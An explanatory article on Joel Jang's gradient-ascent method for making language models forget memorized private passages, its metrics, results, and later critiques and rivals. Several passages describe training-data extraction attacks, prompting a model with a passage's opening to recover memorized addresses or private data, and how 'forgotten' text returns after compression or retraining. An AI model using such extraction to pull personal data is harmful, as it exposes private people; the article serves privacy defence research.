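# Joel Jang and knowledge unlearning in language models

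## The privacy problem and Jang's gradient-ascent method

Joel Jang is a machine learning researcher who has moved from language models to robots. Jang's web page lists a master's degree at KAIST, a South Korean science and technology university; an internship at LG AI Research from July 2022 to May 2023; and a PhD at the University of Washington, begun in September 2023 and on leave since May 2025. Jang became a research scientist in Nvidia's robotics group in March 2025 and was still a project lead there in February 2026, according to *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026). Jang left soon afterwards. That spring, the technology news site The Information reported that Jang had founded a start-up called Dream Labs. In October, Dream Labs published *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), which announced its first robot-control model and $90 million of seed funding.

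Jang's work on forgetting dates from the LG internship. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) proposed knowledge unlearning, a way to make an already trained language model forget chosen passages by running the training step in reverse on them. Machine unlearning was already a field, but most of its work on neural networks dealt with making image classifiers forget a whole class, such as cats or ships. Jang and colleagues believed they were the first to try removing a specific sequence of tokens from a language model.

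### How a model memorizes a passage

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 of them in this case) as the possible next one. Training runs through a very large body of text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens which really came next get higher probabilities. The quantity that training lowers is the negative log-likelihood, or loss:

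L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the parameters, xₜ for the token at position t, and p for the probability the model assigned to that token given all the tokens before it. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Researchers often report the same information as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model that spreads its probability evenly over ten tokens at every position, with the correct one always among them, has a perplexity of 10.

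Much of what a model learns to lower its loss is general, such as grammar, common facts and the usual format of an email. But these patterns don't predict the digits of a particular person's phone number. The model can give those digits a high probability only if its parameters in effect store them, which also lowers the loss. If a passage appears many times in the training data, training adjusts the parameters toward predicting it each time.

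An attacker can extract a memorized passage simply by typing in its beginning and letting the model continue, taking the most probable token at each step. In one test, Jang and colleagues gave a model with 1.3 billion parameters the first 100 tokens of a page listing a publisher's offices around the world. The model produced the New Zealand and London addresses, including the post box and postcode, and made mistakes only in the endings of two web addresses. A publisher's address is harmless, but earlier researchers, whose findings the paper summarizes, had used similar methods to extract names, phone numbers, email addresses, private clinical notes and licensed code. They had also found that extraction gets easier as models get larger.

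### The right to be forgotten

The paper's motive is legal as much as technical. The right to be forgotten is a person's right to have an organization delete personal information about them. Jang and colleagues write that practitioners must therefore delete such information from language models on request. They cite legal scholarship on the right, including a 2013 article on the EU's then-proposed data protection regulation. They assert without argument that the duty extends to a model's parameters, where there is no record to delete.

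Jang and colleagues give two cases of real leaks. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 gave the journalist Melissa Heikkilä details about the editor-in-chief of MIT Technology Review, including family members, a work address and a phone number. The chatbot Iruda produced the exact home addresses and bank account numbers of real people. According to Jang and colleagues, Iruda in 2021 became the first AI system to face a lawsuit under the Personal Information Protection Act. That wording may be too strong, because the title of the article they cite, by Jasmine Park, calls it the first South Korean case in which the Act "was applied" to an AI system, and a regulator can apply an act without anyone suing.

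### The argument against retraining

Developers already had ways to protect privacy, most of which act before or during training. They can use parsers and classifiers to find private information in the training data and then delete it. They can also deduplicate the data by removing repeated copies of a passage. Jang and colleagues credit Nikhil Kandpal and coauthors with showing that deduplicating a model's training text makes that text harder to extract from the model.

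Differential privacy changes the training algorithm instead. It guarantees mathematically that the result of a computation would be nearly the same with or without any one person's data, so nobody can infer much about that person from the result. Developers typically achieve this by limiting how far any single example can move the parameters and by adding random noise. According to Jang and colleagues, this works surprisingly well for fine-tuning an existing model, but a model trained this way from the start performs substantially worse, requires more computation and learns slowly.

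Their main objection is that both approaches require retraining every time somebody asks for deletion. The published version, which Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2023) presented at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), estimates the computing time each method needs on one A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Cleaning the data and retraining takes about 900 days, retraining with differential privacy takes about 1,800 days, and unlearning takes about 0.001 days, or a minute and a half.

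The objection is hard to answer for data cleaning, because deleting a document from the training set does not change a model that has already been trained. It is weaker for differential privacy than the paper suggests, because a model trained that way has a bound on each person's influence before anyone complains, and a single request does not obviously call for another training run. The burden of retraining falls on developers whose models had no such protection, or on people for whom the bound is not enough. Jang and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no direct comparison, because nobody had released a language model pretrained with differential privacy and they could not afford to train one.

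The other objection is that private information often lacks clear boundaries. Following an argument by Hannah Brown and coauthors, Jang and colleagues say that data cleaning assumes private information is easy to identify and specify, and that differential privacy protects only information with clear borders. A parser can find a social security number because it has a fixed format, but much of what people want to keep private has no such format. The paper gives the example of an imaginary Bob, whose record includes a social security number and a note that his ex-wife Alice divorced him and that he is fighting for custody. No pattern identifies the note as private, and because it concerns Alice as much as Bob, it is hard to say whose data a differential privacy guarantee should cover. People also differ in what they consider private, and a developer would have to settle the standard before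 training, when nobody has yet asked for anything. Jang and colleagues think filters on a model's output have the same weakness.

If developers could instead alter the finished model, they could wait for a request, and the person making it could specify what to remove. The paper draws this conclusion, but its abstract limits the advantage to cases where the data vulnerable to extraction "are known a priori", so someone has to supply the exact passages. The boundary problem therefore passes from the developer to the person asking, who may know of one page that mentions the custody case but not of five others. Unlearning may also put third parties at risk. Jang and colleagues note that research on image models found that unlearning one person's data can harm the privacy of others, and they leave the question open for language models.

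### One run of the method

A typical run starts with GPT-Neo, an openly available family of models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, trained on an 825-gigabyte text collection called the Pile. The researchers randomly pick target sequences, the passages the model should forget, from a public set of 15,000 made for a contest in extracting training data. Each passage is 200 tokens long, comes from the Pile and is fairly easy to extract. For the main results, they pick 32.

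All 32 go into one batch. The researchers compute the loss L over the batch and its gradient ∇L, which is the direction of change in the parameters that raises the loss fastest. Then they move the parameters a small distance that way:

θ ← θ + η∇L(θ)

The update differs from ordinary training only in having a plus sign where ordinary training has a minus. The learning rate, η, sets the size of each step, and Jang and colleagues hold it at 5 × 10⁻⁵ throughout. After each step, they measure how much of the passages the model still reproduces, using two scores called extraction likelihood and memorization accuracy. They stop once both scores have fallen to the forgetting threshold, which is the average for each score on text from outside the training data. The 1.3-billion-parameter model needed about 14 passes over the passages on average, each a single update because every passage is in the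 batch.

They chose these settings by trial and error. With the 1.3-billion-parameter model, higher learning rates sped up forgetting but substantially damaged the model's other abilities, while lower rates preserved those abilities but failed to reach the threshold within ten passes. Splitting the passages into smaller batches also hurt general performance, so they used a single batch containing all of them.

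The update uses no retain data, meaning text whose contents the model should still know afterwards. The loss is computed only on the target sequences, so nothing in it rewards the model for keeping its other knowledge or abilities. When these survive, it is because the researchers take a few small steps and stop in time. In later experiments, other researchers pushed the same update further, which often led to collapse, a general loss of ability.

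### What a step does to the probabilities

Why stopping in time matters so much comes out of a short calculation. The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, zⱼ, and turns the scores into probabilities by the rule pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ). Call the token that actually comes next in the passage the correct token, and write z for its score and p for its probability. Its contribution to the loss is

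−log p = −z + log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The derivative of this loss with respect to z is p − 1, and its derivative with respect to any other token's score is that token's probability, pⱼ. Gradient ascent adds a multiple of these derivatives to the scores, so the correct token's score falls in proportion to 1 − p, and every other token's score rises in proportion to its probability.

Suppose there are only three tokens, with probabilities 0.90 for the correct one and 0.06 and 0.04 for the others. A gradient-ascent step of size 1, taken directly on the scores, lowers the correct token's score by 0.10 and raises the others by 0.06 and 0.04. The correct token's probability falls only to about 0.885, so the step barely affects a token the model has firmly memorized.

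If the correct token instead starts at 0.01, with the others at 0.594 and 0.396, the same step lowers its score by 0.99 and its probability to about 0.002. The loss on this token rises by 1.5, about ninety times as much as in the first case. Gradient ascent therefore pushes least when the token is most strongly memorized, and almost at full strength once it has been forgotten. The push never fades after that, and because −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero, the loss has no maximum at which the process would settle.

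In a real model, a gradient-ascent step changes the parameters, not the scores directly. The same parameters produce the model's predictions on all other text, so a large update aimed at a token the model has already forgotten still changes those predictions.

Jang and colleagues found that unlearning raised the models' perplexity on ordinary text, although scores on nine standard benchmarks held up well in the larger models. They suggested that gradient ascent softens the probabilities, spreading them more evenly over the vocabulary but usually leaving the most likely token in place. The probabilities do flatten in the first case of the example above. In the second, the leading token rises from 0.594 to about 0.645 and the one behind it falls from 0.396 to about 0.353, because ascent favors whichever token is already ahead. Softening may therefore describe the early steps of a run, but it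 is a doubtful account of the later ones. A three-token example cannot show what happens on unrelated text, and Jang and colleagues call for further work on it.

An older objective behaves quite differently. The unlikelihood loss is −log(1 − p), summed over the tokens of the passage, and training lowers it in the ordinary way. Its derivative with respect to z is p, so the push on the correct token is strong while the model is confident and dies away as p falls. One step of size 1 on the same two starting points gives:

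| Correct token's probability before | After a gradient-ascent step | After an unlikelihood step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.885 | 0.695 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.0099 |

It is not entirely clear whether Jang and colleagues used unlikelihood training or gradient ascent. The abstract of the 2022 preprint names unlikelihood training as the method, and the preprint gives the equation as −Σ log(1 − p). But its introduction describes reversing gradient descent, and an appendix states that the method is gradient ascent. The ACL version replaces the unlikelihood formula with the ordinary loss, −Σ log p, which is to be maximized. For all three model sizes, the two versions report the same largest gains, to the decimal, on Lambada, a test of predicting a missing word from a long context. Jang and colleagues therefore most likely corrected the description and kept the experiments.

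## How the paper measured forgetting and what it found

Knowledge unlearning stops when two scores have fallen far enough, so the claim that a model has forgotten a passage depends on what those scores can detect. Both scores measure how closely the model's output matches the original when it is given parts of the passage.

### Extraction likelihood and memorization accuracy

Extraction likelihood (EL) is new to the paper. Jang and colleagues give the model the opening of a passage, let it continue by always taking the most probable token, and repeat this for openings of every length up to n tokens from the end. For each continuation a and real remainder b, they compute an overlap:

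overlapₙ(a, b) = (runs of n tokens in a that also occur in b) / (all runs of n tokens in a)

For a passage x of T tokens, EL is the average overlap across all the prompts, where f is the model's continuation:

ELₙ(x) = 1/(T − n) · Σₜ overlapₙ(f(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), (xₜ, …, x_T)), for t from 1 to T − n

Jang and his coauthors set n to 10 because they count ten correct tokens in a row as a successful extraction. A 200-token passage therefore gives 190 prompts.

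Suppose a short passage gives only three prompts. After the first, the model writes something unrelated, so the overlap is 0. After the second, half of the ten-token runs in its continuation occur in the real text, so the overlap is 0.5. After the third, all of them do, so the overlap is 1. EL is the average of the three overlaps, 0.5.

Memorization accuracy (MA) is simpler. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, had used the same quantity, under the name exact memorization, to follow how models memorize during training. It is the share of tokens that the model ranks first when it has all the real tokens before them:

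MA(x) = 1/(T − 1) · Σₜ 1{argmax p(· | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = xₜ}, for t from 1 to T − 1

The term in braces is 1 if the top-ranked token is correct and 0 otherwise. The model predicts each token from the real text before it, so one mistake does not lead to others. In EL, the model continues from its own output, so an early mistake can make everything after it wrong.

### The forgetting threshold

Jang and colleagues count a target sequence as forgotten when its EL and MA scores are both no higher than the model's averages on text it did not see in training. A threshold of zero would be too strict, since a model can predict part of almost any text without having seen it. To calculate the averages, they took 10,000 passages of 200 tokens from the Pile's validation set and matched the mix of sources to that of the training data. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 5.53% for EL and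 34.02% for MA.

In practice, a run usually stops when MA falls below its limit. At the end of the main runs with the 2.7B model, EL averaged 1.6%, well under its limit, while MA averaged 31.0%, just under its own. This probably explains why the choice of n hardly mattered. With n set to 5, 10, 20 or 40, the 1.3B model's average on the classification tasks after unlearning stayed between 49.85 and 49.93.

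The threshold is loose for the kind of detail people most want removed. A 200-token passage passes the MA test with 67 tokens still predicted correctly, and those could include a whole phone number, which a model would have almost no chance of guessing if it hadn't seen it. If the model produced the number only when the prompt ended just before it, EL would barely rise. Jang and colleagues also apply the threshold to the average over a batch of passages, not to each one. With 32 passages and an average EL of 1.6%, one passage could have an EL of 51% if the others were at zero.

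A very low MA score might also lead someone with a copy of the passage to infer that a developer had removed it. In one run on a single passage, the 2.7B model's MA fell to 3.0%, compared with 34% on text it had never seen. Jang and colleagues deliberately left out membership inference attacks, which try to establish whether a text was in the training data, because they were interested in the extraction of specific passages.

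Neither score detects paraphrases, so a model could state in new words that the imaginary Bob is fighting for custody and still score zero on EL. The scores also don't cover prompts from outside the passage, such as a direct question about Bob's divorce.

They also use only the most probable token, whereas chatbots commonly draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) criticize the usual yes-or-no test of extraction for this reason in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. Suppose each of four digits has a probability of 0.4, and another token is slightly more probable each time. Always choosing the most probable token would never produce the four digits, but random draws would produce them about once in 39 attempts (0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026).

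### The main experiment

The passages were already unusually well memorized. According to Google Research's *Training Data Extraction Challenge* (2022), the organizers picked only passages whose endings the model reproduces exactly for at least one prompt length. Such text tends to occur many times in the training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that models generate a sequence that appears ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appears once. The examples that Jang and colleagues print include a software license, a newspaper's complaints notice and the standard notice on a US Supreme Court opinion. A private fact that appears on only one web page is a different case, which their paper does not test separately.

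For each of the three GPT-Neo models, Jang and colleagues drew 32 passages at random, unlearned them together until they reached the threshold, and repeated this with five different draws. They then checked what else the model had lost. Nine classification tasks test language, common sense and science, mostly by having the model choose among given answers. Four dialogue tasks have it write replies, which they score by F1, a measure of word overlap with a reference reply. The averages over the five draws were:

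| Model | | EL (%) | MA (%) | Classification (accuracy) | Dialogue (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 125M | before | 30.9 | 77.4 | 43.4 | 9.4 |
| | after | 1.0 | 27.4 | 39.9 | 2.6 |
| 1.3B | before | 67.6 | 92.2 | 49.8 | 11.5 |
| | after | 1.9 | 30.4 | 49.7 | 8.5 |
| 2.7B | before | 70.4 | 93.4 | 52.3 | 11.5 |
| | after | 1.6 | 31.0 | 51.9 | 11.1 |

The 2.7B model forgot the passages with little loss of performance on these tasks. The 125M model largely lost the ability to hold a conversation, and its dialogue score was 0.0 in one of its five draws. Larger models also needed fewer passes over the text, with about 17 for the smallest, 14 for the middle one and 11 for the largest. Jang and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at unlearning, although three sizes from one family are limited evidence.

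The paper also gives examples of what the models write after unlearning. Given the first 100 tokens of the publisher's page, the unlearned 1.3B model reproduced only about 3% of the remainder and drifted into lines such as "Level two: Great." For an illustrator's blog, it kept repeating one sentence about a computer art project. After the opening of a blogger's biography, it wrote about a British singer's recent singles. The original text is gone in all three cases, but two of the replacements are close to gibberish.

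The dialogue average is more informative than the classification average, because a model can lose a lot of ability without losing points on several of the classification tasks. Before unlearning, the 125M model scored 51.8 on Winogrande, which offers two answers, and 22.5 on MathQA, which offers five. Guessing would score about the same. On PubMedQA, a test of medical questions, the model scored 57.6 both before unlearning and after it in four of the five draws, which suggests that it was giving the same answer to every question.

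### Perplexity

An appendix gives a less comfortable picture. Jang and colleagues measured perplexity on 500 samples from the Pile's validation text and another 500 from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| Model | Pile, before | Pile, after | Wikitext, before | Wikitext, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 125M | 17.8 | 577.6 | 38.3 | 1,986.1 |
| 1.3B | 11.5 | 15.8 | 18.6 | 26.8 |
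| 2.7B | 10.4 | 17.9 | 16.2 | 21.1 |

The smallest model has collapsed. The largest has not, but after unlearning 32 passages it predicts Pile text about as badly as the 125M model, a twentieth of its size, did before any unlearning. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim of "little to no" degradation.

Jang and colleagues attribute the rise in perplexity to flatter probabilities, with the top choices mostly unchanged, and argue that perplexity may not be a suitable measure of a model's general ability after unlearning. This may be true of the 2.7B model. It fits the 1.3B model less well, because that model lost a quarter of its dialogue score, which should not happen if its top choices had barely changed. It does not fit the 125M model at all. Perplexity also matters when software samples tokens at random, because the flatter probabilities then affect what users see.

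### The comparison with deduplication

Jang and colleagues wanted to compare unlearning with Kandpal's deduplication, but Kandpal's models were not public, so they used OPT, a family of models from Meta that comes in the same three sizes as GPT-Neo. On the target passages, the 2.7B version of OPT had an EL of 25.6% and an MA of 69.2%, against 70.4% and 93.4% for GPT-Neo. The researchers took this as confirmation that deduplication helps. When they unlearned GPT-Neo only until it scored below OPT, the 2.7B model needed about five passes and lost no performance on either group of tasks.

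But OPT is a poor stand-in. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) trained their models on only eight named parts of the Pile, along with other collections. They left out GitHub, the Enron emails, FreeLaw (court opinions), PubMed Central (medical papers) and Books3, all of which supply target passages, so OPT may score lower on many passages simply because it never saw them. The way the passages were chosen also favors OPT. The contest asks participants to extract text from GPT-Neo 1.3B, so the organizers presumably chose text that a GPT-Neo model could reproduce, and almost any other model would look more private on those passages.

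The deduplication methods also differed. Zhang and colleagues removed near-identical documents, whereas the model that Kandpal and colleagues tested was trained on data without repeated stretches of 50 tokens or more. Kandpal and colleagues made a like-for-like comparison of two 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on the same web collection, one with the repeats and one without. Across a million samples from each, the deduplicated model emitted about 20 times less training text. That result doesn't show how a deduplicated GPT-Neo would score on EL, but it makes deduplication look like a stronger alternative to unlearning than the OPT figures do. Unlearning still has the advantage that a developer can target a particular passage after a complaint.

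### The comparison with private decoding

The other rival leaves the parameters alone and changes how the model picks each token. Majmudar, Dupuy and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Decoding in Large Language Models*, mix the model's probabilities q with a uniform distribution u over the whole vocabulary:

q′ = λq + (1 − λ)u

Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, setting it to 0 makes every token random, and setting it to 0.9 makes one token in ten effectively random.

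Jang and colleagues adjusted λ in private decoding until the passages met the forgetting threshold. They combined the method with nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely tokens before drawing one. EL was 0.0 at every model size, which is complete protection by their measure, but dialogue scores fell to 7.3, 7.1 and 6.9 from the smallest model to the largest. Unlearning did far better on dialogue at 2.7B, scoring 11.1, but worse at 125M, scoring only 2.6. The paper reports no classification scores for private decoding because the method only affects how a model generates text.

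The damage is unsurprising given Majmudar and colleagues' own test on a different kind of model, with about 2 billion parameters. They found perplexity more than 40% higher once λ fell to 0.7, and they called the model unusable when λ was 0.2 or below. Their formal guarantee caps the factor by which one training example can change the probability of an output. The guarantee is weak at settings where the loss of quality is moderate or small, because the cap there is e⁶⁵ or more.

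*DP-Fusion* (2025) reports the same trade-off on 100 documents from the European Court of Human Rights. As λ rose from 0.1 to 0.9, perplexity fell from 14.2 to 4.0, but the success rate of one privacy attack rose from 16% to 66%. Private decoding has an advantage that the comparison doesn't show, since nobody has to supply the passages in advance, but it degrades every reply to every user.

### The saving in computation

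Jang and colleagues state that unlearning takes 3,500,000 times less computation than retraining for the 2.7B model. Their table lists 4.86 × 10²¹ operations for training OPT at that size and 1.12 × 10¹⁵ for unlearning, a ratio of about 4.3 million. The 3.5 million figure matches the 1.3B row, a harmless slip that understates the savings for the 2.7B model.

More importantly, the count leaves out the checks between updates. They use a standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, and the updates alone, on 32 passages of 200 tokens over 10.8 passes, account for exactly their figure for the 2.7B model. A full EL measurement runs the model over 190 prompts and continuations for each passage, about 38,000 tokens in all. Checking takes only a third as much computation per token because nothing is being updated, but one check still takes roughly 60 times as much computation as one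 update. If they ran a full check after every pass, the saving at 2.7B would still be enormous, but it would shrink to something like 70,000-fold.

### Forgetting many passages at once

The method works less well when more passages are unlearned at once. Jang and colleagues tried batches of 1, 4, 8, 32 and 128, and unlearning 128 substantially harmed models of every size. The 2.7B model averaged 52.3 on the classification tasks before unlearning. After unlearning five different sets of 128 passages, it averaged 50.2, 34.8, 49.8, 38.7 and 48.4. The spread is as worrying as the average, because a developer would not know beforehand which outcome a given set of requests would produce.

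When Jang and his colleagues split the 128 passages into four groups of 32 and unlearned one group after another, the model's average score on the classification tasks hardly fell. Forgotten groups stayed forgotten, and later groups reached the threshold for forgetting after only one or two passes. This is the paper's most useful result for a developer who receives deletion requests over months.

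Why it works is unclear. The number of steps doesn't explain it, at least for the 1.3B model, which reached the threshold in six to nine updates with 128 passages but needed 13 to 15 with 32. Perhaps a gradient averaged over many different passages mainly reflects what they have in common, which is ordinary language. Jang and colleagues suggest that the model forgets later groups quickly because the passages in the contest set resemble each other. Unlearning the first group may instead weaken the model's verbatim recall in general. The paper can't distinguish between these last two explanations because it reports no test on memorized passages that the model wasn't trained to forget.

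### Some kinds of text cost more

To test whether the content of the forgotten text mattered, Jang and colleagues had the 1.3B model unlearn eight passages at a time, going over them exactly ten times. They drew five sets of passages from each of eight parts of the Pile. Before unlearning, the model's average score on the classification tasks was 49.8.

| Type of text | EL before (%) | EL after (%) | Change in classification average (points) |
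| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enron emails | 77.3 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| GitHub licenses | 75.8 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| GitHub code | 63.9 | 0.6 | −1.1 |
| FreeLaw | 60.4 | 12.1 | −1.1 |
| Books3 | 70.2 | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Web pages | 67.8 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| PubMed Central | 71.8 | 0.0 | −2.8 |
| Patent backgrounds | 59.4 | 0.0 | −4.5 |

The gap between emails and patents looks real, since the worst draw of emails (49.0) beat the best draw of patents (48.4). One bad draw of patents, at 38.8, accounts for much of the size of the drop. FreeLaw was the only type whose average EL stayed above the 5.68% threshold for this model, but its five draws also varied widely. Two fell below the threshold, and one ended at 24.1%.

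Jang and colleagues suggest that unlearning structured text, such as code or lists of addresses, damages a model less than unlearning plain English prose. That makes sense if unlearning prose lowers the probability of word sequences that the model uses elsewhere. But software licenses are prose too, and unlearning them lowered the model's score by only a point. The comparison is also less clear because every type of text got ten passes. Gradient ascent keeps changing the model after it has forgotten a passage, so when it forgot a type of text early, more passes remained in which to do damage.

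### The gains on Lambada

The paper's introduction says that unlearning "surprisingly seems to make LMs stronger" and reports gains on Lambada, the missing-word test, of 8.0 points for the 125M model, 10.1 for the 1.3B model and 7.9 for the 2.7B model, which it calls extreme cases. Each gain is the best of 25 runs, with five draws at each of five batch sizes. All three come from batches of 32. Averaged over the five draws at that size, the 1.3B model gained about 4.7 points and the 2.7B model about 2.3, while the 125M model lost about 7, with scores ranging from 2.6 to 45.6.

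The larger models' gains need explaining, but they were not a general improvement. The 1.3B run that gained 10.1 points also had the worst dialogue score of its five draws, 5.8, down from 11.5 before unlearning. The 2.7B run with the best Lambada score also had the worst dialogue score in its group. Jang later returned to the idea that gradient ascent could improve a model.

### Limitations the researchers stated

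Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the forgetting threshold depends on which unseen passages they average over. For example, a threshold from source code alone would probably be higher than one from novels, because code is more repetitive, and the same target sequence could count as forgotten under one threshold but not the other. They repeat their caveats about the missing comparison with differentially private training and the risk to third parties. They also call it naïve to vary the attack by changing the prompt length, since real attacks may be more complicated and may need other defenses.

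## Later tests and criticisms of gradient ascent

Researchers who propose a new way to make language models forget now usually compare it with Jang's method. They call it gradient ascent (GA), and most credit it to Jang and colleagues. Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* that it "has become a standard baseline". Their paper is also one of the sharper critiques of GA, although two of them, Sungmin Cha and Moontae Lee, were coauthors of Jang's paper.

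These comparisons use the same update as Jang and colleagues, but they do not always keep the forgetting threshold that Jang and colleagues used to decide when to stop training. Much of the argument about GA depends on that difference.

### Why models collapse

The most common complaint is that gradient ascent badly damages the model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind OPT, showed this in *Negative Preference Optimization* using TOFU, a benchmark by Pratyush Maini and coauthors. TOFU consists of biographies of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because these authors don't exist, researchers can also train a second model on no data about the forgotten ones and compare the two.

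Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent for ten passes on the 5% version, which covers 200 questions. The model's general usefulness quickly fell to zero. Its resemblance to the retrained model improved briefly and then fell too, and its answers turned into gibberish.

Critics fault gradient ascent (GA) for having no limit on its loss. Because its updates don't weaken, each step can move the model's output by a constant amount, so the distance from the original model can grow in proportion to the number of steps. *SoK* (2025), an overview of the field, points out that GA also gives the model nothing to write in place of the forgotten text.

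Zhang and colleagues' repair, negative preference optimization (NPO), makes the push fade. It borrows from a training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers, and keeps only the worse ones. For an unwanted answer y to a question x, let r be the probability the current model gives y divided by the probability the original model gave it. Training then lowers

L_NPO = (2/β) · average of log(1 + r^β)

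Differentiating this gives the GA update multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods take the same step. With β = 1, the multiplier drops to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as probable as before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as probable. As β approaches zero, the multiplier stays near 1 and NPO becomes GA.

Zhang and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that NPO moves toward collapse exponentially more slowly than GA. NPO combined with ordinary training on retain data was the first method to give reasonable results on forgetting half of the TOFU authors, whereas earlier methods had struggled to forget a tenth.

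Cha and colleagues took another route, the inverted hinge loss. For each token of the passage, training lowers

L_IHL = 1 + p(correct token) − p(most likely other token)

The hinge loss always lies between 0 and 2, so it can't grow without limit. In the earlier example, the correct token has already fallen to a probability of 0.01, with the alternatives at 0.594 and 0.396. A GA step of size 1 on the scores lowers the correct token's score by 0.99. The same step with the hinge loss lowers it by only 0.016 and mostly raises the probability of the leading alternative, from 0.594 to about 0.70. The model therefore stays fluent but gives increasing probability to one wrong token, which could lead it to produce somebody else's phone number.

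They tested the loss on Jang's task of making GPT-Neo models forget 32 passages from the extraction contest, and included the 125M model that had collapsed in 2022. To save computation, they froze the model and trained only small added matrices, a technique called low-rank adaptation. With the usual mix of ascent on the passages and ordinary training on retain data, the model did not forget enough within 20 passes, and more aggressive training destroyed its abilities. With the hinge loss, training the matrices worked about as well as training every parameter, provided that the matrices were initialized from the parts of the model that mattered most for the target passages. Finding those parts requires retain data, which Jang's method did not need.

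By 2026, some researchers no longer considered plain GA a competitive method. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared 14 unlearning methods on TOFU in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* but left out GA, calling it "a degenerate boundary case, not a method". When they ran it on the 10% version of TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter model, the utility score fell to 0.000. The score is a harmonic mean of nine measures, so a single zero makes the whole score zero, but the model's output had also degenerated into noise.

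Yet GA does not always do this. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, argue against GA because it is prone to collapse, but their own TOFU results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 show hardly any loss of utility:

| Model | Match with retrained model (1 is best) | Utility | Overlap with answers to forget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.000 | 0.635 | 0.985 |
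| Retrained without the data | 1.000 | 0.627 | 0.408 |
| GA | 0.014 | 0.633 | 0.486 |
| NPO | 0.007 | 0.632 | 0.463 |
| Huang and colleagues' best | 0.068 | 0.653 | 0.441 |

The first column comes from a statistical test, and researchers usually count a score above 0.05 as a pass. GA and NPO both fail, and NPO scores lower. The rankings of these methods evidently depend a good deal on the model and the settings.

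Huang and colleagues instead train the model to memorize the unwanted text even better, then move the original parameters in the opposite direction. With a single training step and no retain data, this would be exactly gradient ascent. Over many steps the two methods differ, because training toward memorization slows as the loss nears its minimum, while nothing slows gradient ascent.

TOFU is a harder test than Jang's main runs in 2022, which covered only 32 passages and stopped at the threshold. Its 10% version covers 400 answers, and the retain data consists of answers in the same format about similar authors, so damage spreads easily to the retained answers. Zhang and colleagues' curve improves briefly before it falls, which suggests that there is a good moment to stop. But stopping at the threshold makes collapse less likely without removing its cause. It did not protect the smallest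 GPT-Neo model or prevent the damage from batches of 128 passages.

### Text that comes back

A model can stop producing a passage while its parameters still hold most of the information needed to produce it. Extraction likelihood and memorization accuracy would not detect that remaining information.

Jang's two forgetting scores measure only whether a model still recites the deleted text, while later benchmarks test more. According to *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), MUSE, which Weijia Shi and coauthors released in 2024, uses Harry Potter books and BBC news articles to test eight methods on models with 7 billion parameters. It checks six things: whether the model still recites the text, whether it can still answer questions about the contents, whether an outsider can tell that the text was in the training data, how useful the model remains, how well the method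 handles larger deletions, and how well it handles repeated ones.

Qian and colleagues then asked whether forgotten facts stay forgotten. They took questions that a model no longer answered correctly after unlearning and tried again under changed conditions. One was quantization, which compresses a model by storing its parameters at lower precision. Another was drawing tokens at random. The table gives the percentage of forgotten answers to direct questions that returned:

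| Model | GA, compressed | GA, random draws | NPO, compressed | NPO, random draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 85.7 | 42.4 | 82.3 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 79.7 | 18.0 | 82.1 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 77.7 | 82.6 | 86.9 | 39.0 |

Compression undid most of the forgetting in every case, and negative preference optimization (NPO), which was meant to fix collapse, did no better than gradient ascent. With the 8B model, gradient ascent cut accuracy by 72% on direct questions but by only 33% on indirect ones, which lead to the same fact by ruling out the alternatives.

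The usual explanation for the compression result is that unlearning changes the parameters very little, to preserve the model's abilities, and rounding then returns many of them to their old values. If so, Jang's method is vulnerable because the few small steps that keep the model from collapsing are also the kind of change that rounding can erase. Developers routinely compress models to save money, so a passage could return without anyone attacking the model. *QUAIL* (2026) proposes a hinge-like loss, broadly similar to Cha and colleagues', that takes compression into account.

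Further training can also restore forgotten text. Yin and colleagues retrained each of their 14 unlearned models on 20 of the 400 forgotten TOFU answers and tested it on the rest. The overlap between the models' answers and the forgotten ones averaged 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 14 did not include plain GA, but the most similar method, which combines ascent with ordinary training on retain data, scored 0.43.

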